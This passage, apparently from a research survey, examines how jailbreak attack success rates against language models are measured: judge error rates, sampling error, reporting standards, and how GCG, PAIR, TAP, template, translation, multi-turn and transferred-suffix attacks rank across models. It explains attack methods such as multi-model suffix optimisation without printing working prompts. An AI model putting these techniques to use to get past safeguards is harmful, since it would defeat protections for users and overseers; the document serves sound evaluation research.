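The oldest automatic judge is a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". A response that contains none of them counts as a success, even if it is gibberish. HarmBench instead provides a classifier, a version of Llama 2 13B trained to recognise whether a response carries out a given request. Other judges are general-purpose language models with written instructions.

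StrongREJECT, the benchmark by Souly and colleagues, asks a language model three questions about each response: whether it is a refusal, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The last two answers are ratings from 1 to 5, which the program rescales to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

A refusal scores 0. A response rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness gets a score of (0.75 + 0.5)/2 = 0.625. Souly and colleagues also trained a small model to reproduce these scores.

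*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) tested six judges on 300 responses, taking the majority verdict of three experts as correct. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the formula for judge error to these measurements.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positives | False negatives | Expected ASR if true rate is 10% | Expected ASR if true rate is 50% |
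|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% | 67% | 78% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% | 12% | 24% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% | 33% | 57% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% | 21% | 51% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 18% | 50% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% | 20% | 53% |

When refusal phrases are used to judge success, a true difference of 40 percentage points between attack success rates is measured as only 11. Even Llama-3-70B, the judge that agreed best with the experts, would measure a true rate of 10% as 20%, because failed attacks would outnumber successful ones nine to one and more of them would be misjudged. The error rates could differ on ordinary attack data, since a third of the 300 items used to measure them were harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

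A judge can't be expected to agree with people more often than people agree with one another. The three experts agreed on about 95% of the attack responses, and in *GuidedBench* (2025) two experts agreed on 93.43% of 700 cases.

Souly and colleagues compared judges' scores for 1,361 responses with the median score from five people. On a scale from 0 to 1, checking for refusal phrases overrated responses by 0.48 on average, while the HarmBench classifier and the StrongREJECT instructions each overrated them by about 0.01. For 17 attack methods, the HarmBench and StrongREJECT rankings had correlations of 0.82 and 0.85 with the human ranking. The ranking based on refusal phrases had a correlation of −0.39, so it tended to put the worse attacks first. The likely reason they found is that attacks that get past refusals often also make the model less capable, so it gives useless answers.

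Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Across three models, its success rate was 96.0% when responses were checked for refusal phrases and 2.7% when Qwen3-30B judged them using the StrongREJECT instructions. In 31 of 50 responses they checked, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English.

GCG's rates in the same study also depended on the judge, with 50 requests per model and one response per request:

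| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 34% | 90% | 74% |
| Trained classifier | 4% | 36% | 24% |
| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT instructions | 18% | 34% | 28% |

Vicuna looks almost three times as vulnerable as Llama 2 when attack success is measured with refusal phrases, nine times as vulnerable with the classifier, and about twice as vulnerable with Qwen3-30B.

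Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum number of tokens in a response could also change the success rate by up to 30% when the judge looked for refusal phrases. A longer response has more room for a warning that contains one of these phrases. HarmBench therefore fixes the maximum at 512 tokens. It also tests judges on three kinds of response that are hard to judge: a refusal followed by compliance, a random harmless paragraph, and harmful text that answers a different request.

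Newer judges do better on mixed data. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judging methods on 400 labelled responses, some of them from GCG attacks. JADES, which breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, judged 92.3% of the responses correctly and counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successful. StrongREJECT judged 89.5% correctly and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. The developers of JADES built this data set, but JADES also did best on a second set from another group.

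### Errors that vary with the model and the attack

Plain refusals are easy to judge, so a test set with many refusals can make a judge look better than it is. Mu's second data set contained no refusals, and only 73 of its 330 responses were successes. A judge that always answered "failure" would have been right 78% of the time. A judge using the JailbreakBench instructions was right 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the responses it marked as successes were real successes.

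*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a harder test. People labelled 6,642 responses that the small trained StrongREJECT model had flagged as harmful, and found only 1,437, or 22%, to be harmful. On a balanced selection of these responses, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. This is consistent with Mu's higher figures, because the selection left out almost every response that a judge could easily recognise as a failure. The doubtful responses that remained matter most when an attack makes thousands of tries and needs only one to pass.

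One such attack, Best-of-N, sends randomly altered versions of a request, up to 10,000 in this study. In one comparison with other attacks, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

An attack may also learn to exploit a judge that guides its search. On responses from Llama-3.1-8B, *A Coin Flip for Safety* measured how often a judge called JailJudge scored a harmful response higher than a harmless one. The rate was 64% for ordinary GCG and 48%, slightly worse than guessing, for GCG with the judge-guided REINFORCE objective.

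Judges can also miss harmful responses. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested three small general-purpose models as judges on 596 labelled responses, and they flagged between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones. The HarmBench classifier flagged 97%, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was harmless.

Bin Safi found one cause of such misses by having eight language models sort the same 900 responses from Qwen2.5-7B into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Three models with eight or nine billion parameters had the lowest shares, mostly because they labelled compliant answers as evasions when the attack had framed them as fiction or history. In a second set of 900 responses, Llama-3.1-8B labelled none as compliance but still agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of them, because most were refusals.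 When people labelled a sample from this set, their labels implied a compliance rate of about 28%.

Such errors can distort comparisons between models. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks over several messages, two recent judges differed by about 30% on the success rates for DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of responses could raise a judge's false negative rate (the share of harmful responses it missed) by 24 percentage points.

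Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% on a Claude Haiku model and 40% on a Claude Sonnet model. A judge based on ChatGPT gave rates of 64% and 36%, respectively. Using the same judge for every model is therefore not enough to make a comparison fair.

### Sampling error

Even with a perfect judge, the result depends on which requests happen to be in the test. For a true rate $p$ and $n$ independent requests, the standard error is

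$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a success rate of 50% measured on 100 requests, the standard error is 5 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is about twice that, or ±10 points. With 50 requests, the number Nguyen and colleagues used, the margin is ±14 points. Reducing it to ±3 takes about 1,000 requests. Near-duplicate requests, such as those in AdvBench, add less information than new ones, so the true margin is wider than these figures.

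If two attacks use the same requests, the results for each request are more informative than the totals. Suppose attack A succeeds on 50 of 100 requests and attack B on 60. If B succeeds wherever A does and on ten more, the attacks differ on only those ten requests, and all ten favour B. If the attacks were equally good, all ten would favour the same attack only about once in 500 comparisons. But if A alone succeeds on 30 requests and B alone on 40, the difference could easily be due to chance.

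The margin covers only the choice of requests. Li and colleagues found that GCG suffixes for the same model can differ greatly in success rate, so a test of one suffix is weak evidence about the algorithm, however many requests it includes. Judges also add some noise. Bin Safi ran the reference judge three times on the same 900 responses, and its verdicts differed between runs on 12.1% of them. These differences largely cancelled out in the overall rate, which stayed between 16.6% and 17.0%, but they could matter in a breakdown with few responses per row.

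### What a table must state

A table of success rates needs to give the following for each number, unless it is the same throughout:

- **Requests:** their source and number, how the researchers filtered them, and whether the search used the same ones.
- **Attack:** the source and attacked models, whether each request has its own sequence or all share a universal one, the search budget, and any judge that guided the search.
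- **Responses:** the exact model version, system prompt, chat template, temperature and maximum length.
- **Counting rule:** the value of $K$, and whether the tries differ in suffix, settings or only random sampling.
- **Judge:** its version, instructions and threshold, with error rates against human labels for each attacked model and attack.
- **Baseline and uncertainty:** the result for unmodified requests with the same number of tries, and the variation between requests and between repeated searches.

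Two attack success rates can be compared even if some details of their measurement differ. A comparison of attacks can include different search methods, as long as the budgets and counting rules match. A comparison of models must use the same requests and attack budget, and the judge's errors must be similar across models or corrected for.

Bin Safi adds that studies should publish how often the judge used each label, because a column with no "compliance" would have exposed the failure of Llama-3.1-8B without any human labels. Publishing the verdict on every response would allow more checks. For example, a reader could use the verdicts on all 392 responses per request to calculate a one-shot rate for Generation Exploitation and compare it with GCG's 31%. The published 89% isn't enough to calculate that rate.

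## Success rates across models and attack families

Token optimisation is one of several ways to get past a model's refusals. Large studies have compared it with other attacks on the same requests, and how a model ranks against other models often depends on the attack.

### The attack families

GCG and related searches need the source model's weights. In a direct attack, they test whether any short token sequence, even a meaningless one, can make that model comply.

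A fixed template is a handwritten text with a gap for the request, often built around a fictional character or an imaginary mode without rules. The attacker needs only ordinary chat access and does not run a search. Using a template tests whether reframing the request is enough to get past a refusal.

In PAIR and TAP, a second language model writes the prompts. PAIR's attacker model sends a rewritten request and revises it based on the response, while TAP follows several lines of revision at once. Both need only the attacked model's outputs, and they test whether its refusals depend on the wording of a fluent request. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), PAIR found working prompts for several models within a few dozen queries, whereas GCG needed orders of magnitude more.

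Repeated-sampling attacks, such as Generation Exploitation and Best-of-N, send the same request many times with small changes to its text or to the sampling settings. They test whether a model that nearly always refuses will occasionally comply.

A multi-turn attack spreads the request over a conversation. The attacker, a person or a model, adapts each message to the replies so far. This tests whether the attacked model keeps refusing once its own earlier replies are part of the prompt.

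Other attacks disguise the request by encoding it or by translating it into a language with little training data. They test whether safety training covers every form of text the model can read. Some attacks combine families. AutoDAN applies a genetic algorithm to handwritten templates, and LAA adds tokens found by random search to a template.

### Rankings that depend on the attack

In early 2024, Mazeika and colleagues used HarmBench to compare 18 attacks on 33 models, all now several generations old. The table gives some of the attacks' success rates on the 200 requests that needed no extra context and did not ask for copyrighted text.

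| Attacked model | Plain request | GCG | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN | Fixed templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.0% | 34.5% | 7.5% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.0% | 36.0% | 7.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 21.5% | 90.0% | 65.5% | 67.3% | 89.5% | 47.5% |
| Orca 2 7B | 41.0% | 56.0% | 69.5% | 74.5% | 97.5% | 51.9% |
| Zephyr 7B | 83.0% | 90.5% | 70.0% | 83.0% | 97.5% | 83.4% |
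| R2D2 | 1.0% | 0.0% | 57.5% | 76.5% | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 10.0% | – | 38.5% | 43.7% | – | 3.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | – | 2.0% | 2.0% | – | 0.0% |

Over all 400 text requests, GCG's success rate ranged from 5.5% on R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues had trained to resist GCG, to 69.8% on Mistral 7B. The second-lowest rate was 30.0%, on Llama 2 13B.

R2D2 resisted GCG better than Llama 2 did but was far more vulnerable to PAIR and TAP. Orca 2 appears safer than Vicuna under GCG but less safe under every other attack listed. Mazeika and colleagues found no open model that resisted every attack and no attack that worked on every open model.

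GCG had the highest average success rate on the 200 requests, at 69.1%. But this average excludes closed models such as Claude 2, which lowered the averages for PAIR and TAP. The Claude models also came with filters that the researchers could not remove, so the low success rates against them don't measure the models' own resistance alone.

An attack's success rate also depends on how often the model complies with plain requests. Zephyr's developers had not trained it to avoid harmful answers, and it complied with 83.0% of the requests without any attack. GCG raised this to 90.5%, so its suffixes can only have added a little. GCG reached almost the same rate on Vicuna, which had complied with only 21.5% of the plain requests.

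*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, ACL computational linguistics conference, 2025) tested 17 attacks on nine models, using 160 requests and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues later criticised some of those requests as harmless. The fixed template in the table is the most successful of the three that *JailbreakRadar* tested.

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
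|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 52% | 31% | 39% | 38% | 49% |
| Fixed template | 99% | 13% | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| Translation into Zulu | 18% | 8% | 21% | 76% | 49% |
| GCG | 87% | 56% | 48% | – | – |
| PAIR | 76% | 48% | 41% | 80% | 92% |
| TAP | 74% | 44% | 43% | 71% | 76% |
| LAA | 100% | 88% | 55% | 74% | 100% |
| Generation Exploitation (any of 50) | 95% | 72% | 44% | – | – |

The template worked on every request to DeepSeek-V3 and on none to Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 answered 39% of the same requests without the template, so the template itself must have triggered refusals. Chu and colleagues suggest that the newer Llama models had learned to recognise popular templates. Translating requests into Zulu produced a very different ranking, succeeding about four times as often on GPT-4 as on Vicuna.

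Compared with plain requests, GCG raised the success rate by 35 percentage points on Vicuna, 25 on Llama 2 and 9 on Llama 3.1. The effect of attacks also varied by type of request. Averaged over all attacks and models, they raised the success rate from 3% to 42% for illegal activities but lowered it from 86% to 70% for political activities.

### Tests of newer models

Maple and colleagues' October 2026 benchmark tested eight open-weight models against 11 published types of single-message attack. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that put the request inside a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encodings, small changes to the text and direct orders to ignore the rules produced them only 12.0% to 14.9% of the time, not much more often than plain requests.

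The attacks had the largest effect on requests that models normally refuse. For violent crimes, the share of unsafe responses rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, while for sexual content it fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. The absolute figures are uncertain because the automatic judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe responses in its calibration data as unsafe. That error rate can't apply to the whole benchmark, because the judge flagged a much smaller share of all responses.

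DeepSeek-V4-Pro was one of the three models whose unsafe responses became rarer under attack. A blog post by the cloud company Ubicloud, a weaker source, gave it 93.5 out of 100 for resistance to the PAIR and GCG attacks in JailbreakBench. But *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model refused every plain request in several high-risk areas, yet simple prompt-based attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. The three tests used different requests and judges, but such large differences suggest that the choice of attacks mattered most. A good score against one set of attacks may therefore be a poor guide to a model's resistance to others.

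FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures how much an attacker has to spend. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a program that combines known jailbreak techniques into many prompts. The program searches for a universal jailbreak, which FAR.AI defines as a reusable attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as cyberattacks. Each model is tested together with its filters and other safeguards.

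In July 2026, finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. A cost estimate is more informative than a success rate of zero because it also indicates how hard the testers tried. This estimate applies only to this program, and FAR.AI notes that a skilled attacker could probably find more jailbreaks.

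Testers can also measure how long an expert needs to jailbreak a model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for FAR.AI, Davies (2025) reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found jailbreaks for every leading model it tested. Over six months, the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models.

### One message or a whole conversation

Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 closed models with both single messages and conversations. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports results for 2,006 single-message prompts per model and 6,986 attack attempts within conversations in total. The table shows nine of the models.

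| Attacked model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Single-message attacks succeeded at almost the same rate against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning. In conversations, attacks succeeded least often against Nova 2 Lite and most often against Grok, out of all 15 models. GPT-5.4 looks much safer than Nova 2 Lite against single messages but less safe in conversations.

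The single-message and conversation tests used different prompts, so the difference between a model's two rates doesn't isolate the effect of having a conversation. Comparing models within a column is safer. The conversation rates are less precise than the number of attempts suggests, because each model had only about 97 conversations and attempts within a conversation are related. Even so, the gap between Nova 2 Lite and Grok is too large to be due to chance.

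Conley and Chang also compared five strategies for the conversations. Average success rates across the models ranged from 20.04% for Crescendo to 29.89% for role-play. But within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart, so the model mattered far more than the strategy.

Attack success rates also depend on a model's settings. Turning on reasoning mode in Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved the attacks' success rate in conversations. The model's rank could therefore change with this setting, which a ranking that lists only model names doesn't show.

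### Model size

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG directly against Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and GPT-OSS-20B, which have about 0.5, 1 and 20 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the attacks successful on 62.6%, 39.9% and 4.0% of AdvBench requests, respectively. Tan and colleagues concluded that GCG becomes less effective as models grow, probably because a larger model's loss is harder to minimise.

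Comparing three models from different companies can't isolate the effect of size, because Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI used different training data, safety training and chat templates. Any of these differences could have produced the same order. GPT-OSS-20B also writes out its reasoning before answering, which may make the usual target opening a poor fit.

The searches were also short, each testing 100 candidate suffixes per step for 200 steps. That total of 20,000 is about 8% of the 256,000 tested in a standard GCG run. If larger models merely need longer searches, such short ones would exaggerate their robustness. On a second set of requests, for harmful computer code, the success rates were 66.1%, 63.4% and 12.3%, so the difference between the two smaller models almost disappeared.

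Comparing models of different sizes from the same developer removes some of these differences. Mazeika and colleagues did this for six families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found no link between size and robustness. On the 200 requests in the first table, GCG succeeded 34.5%, 28.0% and 36.0% of the time on the three Llama 2 models, from smallest to largest. GCG's success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points within any one family, which could be due to chance, but ranged from about 30% to 90% between families.

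Later studies disagree on whether larger models are more vulnerable. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) tested smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of a larger one. GCG's success rate rose from 33.44% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55.31% at 32 billion. At the smallest size, it was slightly lower than the rate for requests without a suffix, so the suffixes had no measurable benefit. *JailBound* (2026), which used a different attack, found medium-sized models the most vulnerable in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma series.

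Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional*, found that published jailbreak prompts, mostly templates, succeeded much less often on larger models. They succeeded on 70.8% of requests to Qwen2.5-0.5B, 51.2% to the 7B version and 12.6% to the 72B version. For Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters, the rates were 65.6%, 53.8% and 17.4%.

The small models also complied more often with plain requests, so Pal compared the odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, before and after adding the jailbreak prompt. If $p_1$ is the success rate for plain requests and $p_2$ the rate with the prompt, the change in the log-odds is

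$$s=\ln\frac{p_2/(1-p_2)}{p_1/(1-p_1)}.$$

The jailbreak prompts raised the rate on Qwen2.5-0.5B from 11.8% to 70.8% (59.0 percentage points) and on the 72B version from 1.8% to 12.6% (10.8 points). The odds rose by factors of 18 and 8, respectively ($s$ = 2.90 and 2.06). Across all 12 models in the study, $s$ ranged from 1.7 to 2.9. Much of the large model's advantage under attack was therefore already present for plain requests.

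The models in Pal's experiment differed in more than size. The small models ran locally with their weights compressed to 4 bits, while the large ones ran on commercial servers, and the sampling settings differed. Pal did not run the same model both ways, which would have shown how much these differences mattered.

Fixed templates showed the opposite trend in HarmBench, where their success rate rose from 28.4% on the 7B version of the original Qwen to 42.2% on the 72B version. Alibaba may have trained the larger models of the later generation more thoroughly, or the difference may come from the templates or from how Pal ran the models. Success rates can also differ greatly between models of similar size from different companies. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found success rates of 18.4% on Llama 3.1 8B and 62.0% on Mistral 7B.

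A cleaner test of size uses Pythia, a family of research models trained on the same data at many sizes. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) used GCG to make these models misclassify text and measured how quickly the success rate rose as the attacker used more computation. On four tasks, including spam detection, it generally rose more slowly for larger models. On two others, checking a password and comparing the lengths of words, size made little difference. None of these tasks tested refusal, so the result supports only the idea that size can make the search harder.

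### Safety training, capability and fit

An attack can succeed less often on one model than on another for at least three reasons. The first model may have had better safety training, it may lack an ability the attack depends on, or the attack may suit it less well.

Three models in HarmBench help to separate these causes. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna and Orca 2 all started from the same pretrained weights, so neither size nor pretraining can explain the differences in their attack success rates. Every attack succeeded less often on Llama 2 Chat than on Vicuna, and the obvious explanation is the extensive safety training Meta had given Llama 2 Chat.

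GCG succeeded on 90.0% of requests to Vicuna but only 56.0% to Orca 2, and safety training doesn't explain the gap. Orca 2's developers had not specifically trained it for safety, and it complied with plain requests almost twice as often as Vicuna. It could also give harmful answers, since AutoDAN succeeded on 97.5% of the same requests, so GCG must have suited Orca 2 less well. Perhaps Orca 2 rarely begins its answers with the standard target opening, a problem that Zhu and colleagues later found with Llama 3.

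Capability matters most for disguised requests. A model that can't read Zulu won't answer a harmful question in Zulu, however poor its safety training. Chu and colleagues think this is why translation worked so much better on GPT-4 than on most other models. Maple and colleagues describe a capability threshold below which a model fails to understand the disguised request. Above it, the attack works unless the safety training covers that kind of disguise. A tester could check whether a model understands an encoding by using it for a harmless request, such as one for a weather forecast. If the model can't answer that, its failure to answer a harmful request in the same encoding isn't evidence that it refused.

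The judge's criteria determine whether a model's capability also affects the measured success rates of attacks in plain language. HarmBench counts any clear attempt to carry out a request as a success, even if the answer contains mistakes, so a weak model's errors do not lower the attack success rate. Requests for copyrighted text are an exception, because the response must contain the actual text. Success rates on these requests rose for the largest models, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the smaller ones could not reproduce the text.

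More capable models are not necessarily more resistant to jailbreaks. Davies reports that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$), and attributes recent gains in resistance to work on safeguards.

Even identical safety training can leave models with different weaknesses. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 pretrained models of 1 billion parameters each. Three models were pretrained on each of 25 datasets, differing only in their random seed. The researchers then safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, which produced 150 models.

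For each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, the researchers measured how often each model failed to refuse over 20 responses. These rates had a correlation of 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 between models from two runs on the same data, and 0.779 between models from runs on different data. Which prompts worked therefore depended more on the particular pretraining run than on the training data. Chang and colleagues also repeated one run twice with its original seed on their own hardware. The resulting models agreed with the original, and with each other, barely more than models from runs with different seeds did.

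The best attack can change as a result. Chang and colleagues ranked 91 jailbreak templates on each model. Two models had the same best template in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. If a template works on one company's model and not on another's, the cause may therefore be chance in pretraining rather than better safety training. A difference across many attacks is stronger evidence of better safety training.

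All the models still shared much of the weakness. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on another model trained separately on the same data. The second model's rate of failing to refuse them was 93% of the first's. The training data also mattered more for how often a model complied overall, accounting for an estimated 49% of the variation, with a margin of error from 12% to 70%.

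These prompts came from public collections, and nobody had optimised them for any of the 150 models. GCG computes a suffix from the weights of a particular model, so its suffixes could depend even more on the random details of one training run.

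## Transfer to models the sequence was not optimised on

Success rates for transfer attacks range from 0% to 100% across studies. They help show how far language models share weaknesses, because a sequence that exploited only details specific to one model should fail on all others.

Adversarial prompts were known to transfer between models before GCG appeared in 2023. Zou and colleagues, who introduced GCG, cite work by Jones and colleagues that optimised a set of three-token prompts on GPT-2 to produce toxic text and found that about half also worked on OpenAI's davinci-002. Zou and colleagues went further by optimising sequences on several models at once and testing them on commercial chatbots.

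### Optimising on several models at once

If a suffix has to work on two models, the search can't rely on a quirk that only one of them has. Zou and colleagues therefore extended their universal search from several requests to several models. For a suffix $s$, the search minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(s)=\sum_{m}\sum_{j}\mathcal{L}_{m,j}(s),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{m,j}$ is the token-forcing loss on source model $m$ for request $j$. The search still adds requests one at a time, builds its shortlists from the summed gradients and keeps the candidate with the lowest total loss, but the sums now cover every source model.

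Suppose the target is "Ahoy" and there are two source models, A and B. Ending the suffix with "ship" gives a loss of 0.2 on A and 2.0 on B, while "rope" gives 0.6 and 0.5. A search on A alone would choose "ship", which makes A open with "Ahoy" 82% of the time but B only 14%. The joint search adds the losses from both models and chooses "rope", because its total is 1.1 rather than 2.2. This lowers the probability of "Ahoy" to 55% on A but raises it to 61% on B.

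Adding up the gradients only makes sense if the models share a tokenizer. Each gradient has one entry per vocabulary token, so a given entry must refer to the same token in every model. If entry 7 stands for "ship" in one vocabulary and "rope" in another, the sum of the two entries is meaningless. The vocabularies may also differ in size, in which case the gradients have different lengths. Methods that search over embeddings have a further problem, because each model has its own embeddings even when they share a tokenizer.

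The four source models in the 2023 experiments, two Vicunas and two Guanacos, all derive from Meta's LLaMA and share its tokenizer. Requiring a shared tokenizer thus favours closely related source models, although the aim is to reach unrelated ones. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) could search on two Llama 2 models together, but this requirement kept them from combining either with Gemma or Starling. A finished suffix can be tried on a model with any tokenizer, because the attacker pastes it as text.

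Each extra source model adds to the computation needed. With four source models, a 500-step search over 25 requests takes up to 25.6 million forward passes, four times as many as with one.

### The 2023 transfer rates

Zou and colleagues made three suffixes this way. Two came from searches on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Vicuna models with different random seeds, and the third came from a search that also included the two Guanaco models. All three searches used the same 25 requests. The researchers then tested the suffixes with 388 other requests on commercial models that are now several generations old.

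| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
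| Any of the four suffixes above works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row, which the paper calls an ensemble, counts a request as a success if any of the three short suffixes or the joined one works. The best short suffix alone succeeded on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5, 34.5% to GPT-4, 36.1% to Google's PaLM-2 and 1.8% to Claude 2. Success was also easier to achieve for PaLM-2, because it ran at its default sampling settings with eight tries at each prompt, while the OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at a temperature of 0. Its ensemble rate of 66.0% therefore allows up to 32 responses per request, compared with four for GPT-4.

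The paper's introduction also gives success rates of up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a later summary gives 87.9% and 53.6%. The figures in the table are easier to interpret because they come with the number of requests and the counting rule.

A suffix that worked better on one model could work worse on another. When the Guanaco models were added to the search, the success rate rose sharply on Claude 1 and fell slightly on GPT-4, but each setting produced only one or two suffixes, so these changes may be partly due to chance. Joining the suffixes together raised the rate on GPT-3.5 to 79.6% but lowered it on PaLM-2 to 14.4%. GPT-4 more often failed to interpret the request and responded with a clarifying question when a long run of meaningless text followed the request.

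Factors other than the suffix and the model also affect the success rates. Zou and colleagues suspected that a filter in Claude's chat interface blocked some requests before they reached the model, so the 2.1% may partly reflect the filter. On GPT-3.5, nearly all the failed attacks succeeded after one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request, so those failures were partly due to the wording.

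Several open models complied with nearly all requests, but this isn't always evidence of transfer. On Pythia-12B, the plain instruction to start with "Sure, here's" worked about as well as the suffixes. GPT-3.5 is a better test because that instruction barely helped there. However, Vicuna, one of the source models, was trained on ChatGPT's responses, which may have given Vicuna and GPT-3.5 similar weaknesses.

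### Overfitting to the source models

A lower loss on the source models doesn't always mean better transfer. When Zou and colleagues optimised a sequence on four Vicuna and Guanaco models, the loss fell steeply in the first half of the search and then levelled off. The success rate on commercial models rose in the first half but fell in the second, which they took as a sign of overfitting. The later token swaps still lowered the loss slightly, but probably because they fitted details of the source models that other models did not share.

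Overfitting may explain why some studies that run longer searches find little transfer. Meade and colleagues let each search run for up to 24 hours, averaging about 1,730 steps instead of 500, so their suffixes might have transferred better if they had stopped earlier. However, when they repeated part of the 2023 experiment with 500 steps, those suffixes did not work on Llama-2-7B-Chat either, so search length alone can't explain the failure on that model.

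A search can also overfit to the requests it uses, because it can keep lowering its average loss by raising the probability of target openings that already succeed. How much this matters seems to vary. In experiments by Meade and colleagues, suffixes for four models with only light safety training raised the rate of harmful responses more on 25 new AdvBench requests than on the 25 used in the search. The suffixes also worked on questions about controversial topics and requests for hate speech, neither of which the search had covered.

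Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr found a steeper decline in attacks on AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026). Their universal GCG sequences for Qwen3-4B lost much of their effect as the tasks became less similar to those used to optimise the sequences. Prompts that another model wrote using the TAP method lost little of their effect on the same agent.

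### Models that resist transferred sequences

In the 2024 preprint *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade and colleagues tested how general the 2023 results were. "Trigger" is their word for an adversarial sequence, and "universal" here refers to models rather than requests. They repeated the searches on three of the 2023 sets of source models, made three suffixes for each set, and tried them on 13 open models.

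The reported figure is the number of percentage points a suffix added to the success rate for plain requests, rather than the success rate itself, so that a model that complies anyway would not look like a case of transfer. The tests used the same 25 requests as the search, so unfamiliar requests could not be the reason for a failure.

The suffixes had almost no effect on six of the 13 models, two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families. Developers had trained these six for safety with preference optimisation, a group of methods that includes RLHF. The suffixes worked better on some of the other seven models, including MPT-7B-Chat and Koala-7B, but failed on OpenChat-3.5. The gradient-free attacks BEAST and AutoDAN showed much the same pattern.

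These results are compatible with those from 2023. When Meade and colleagues used the original settings and judge, they got similar rates on the four models with published figures. But in that experiment the suffixes had been optimised on three of those four, so only the MPT-7B-Chat rate measured transfer. The 2023 paper gave no transfer rate for Llama 2. Suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 again but had little effect on GPT-4. The two studies therefore differ mainly in which models were attacked.

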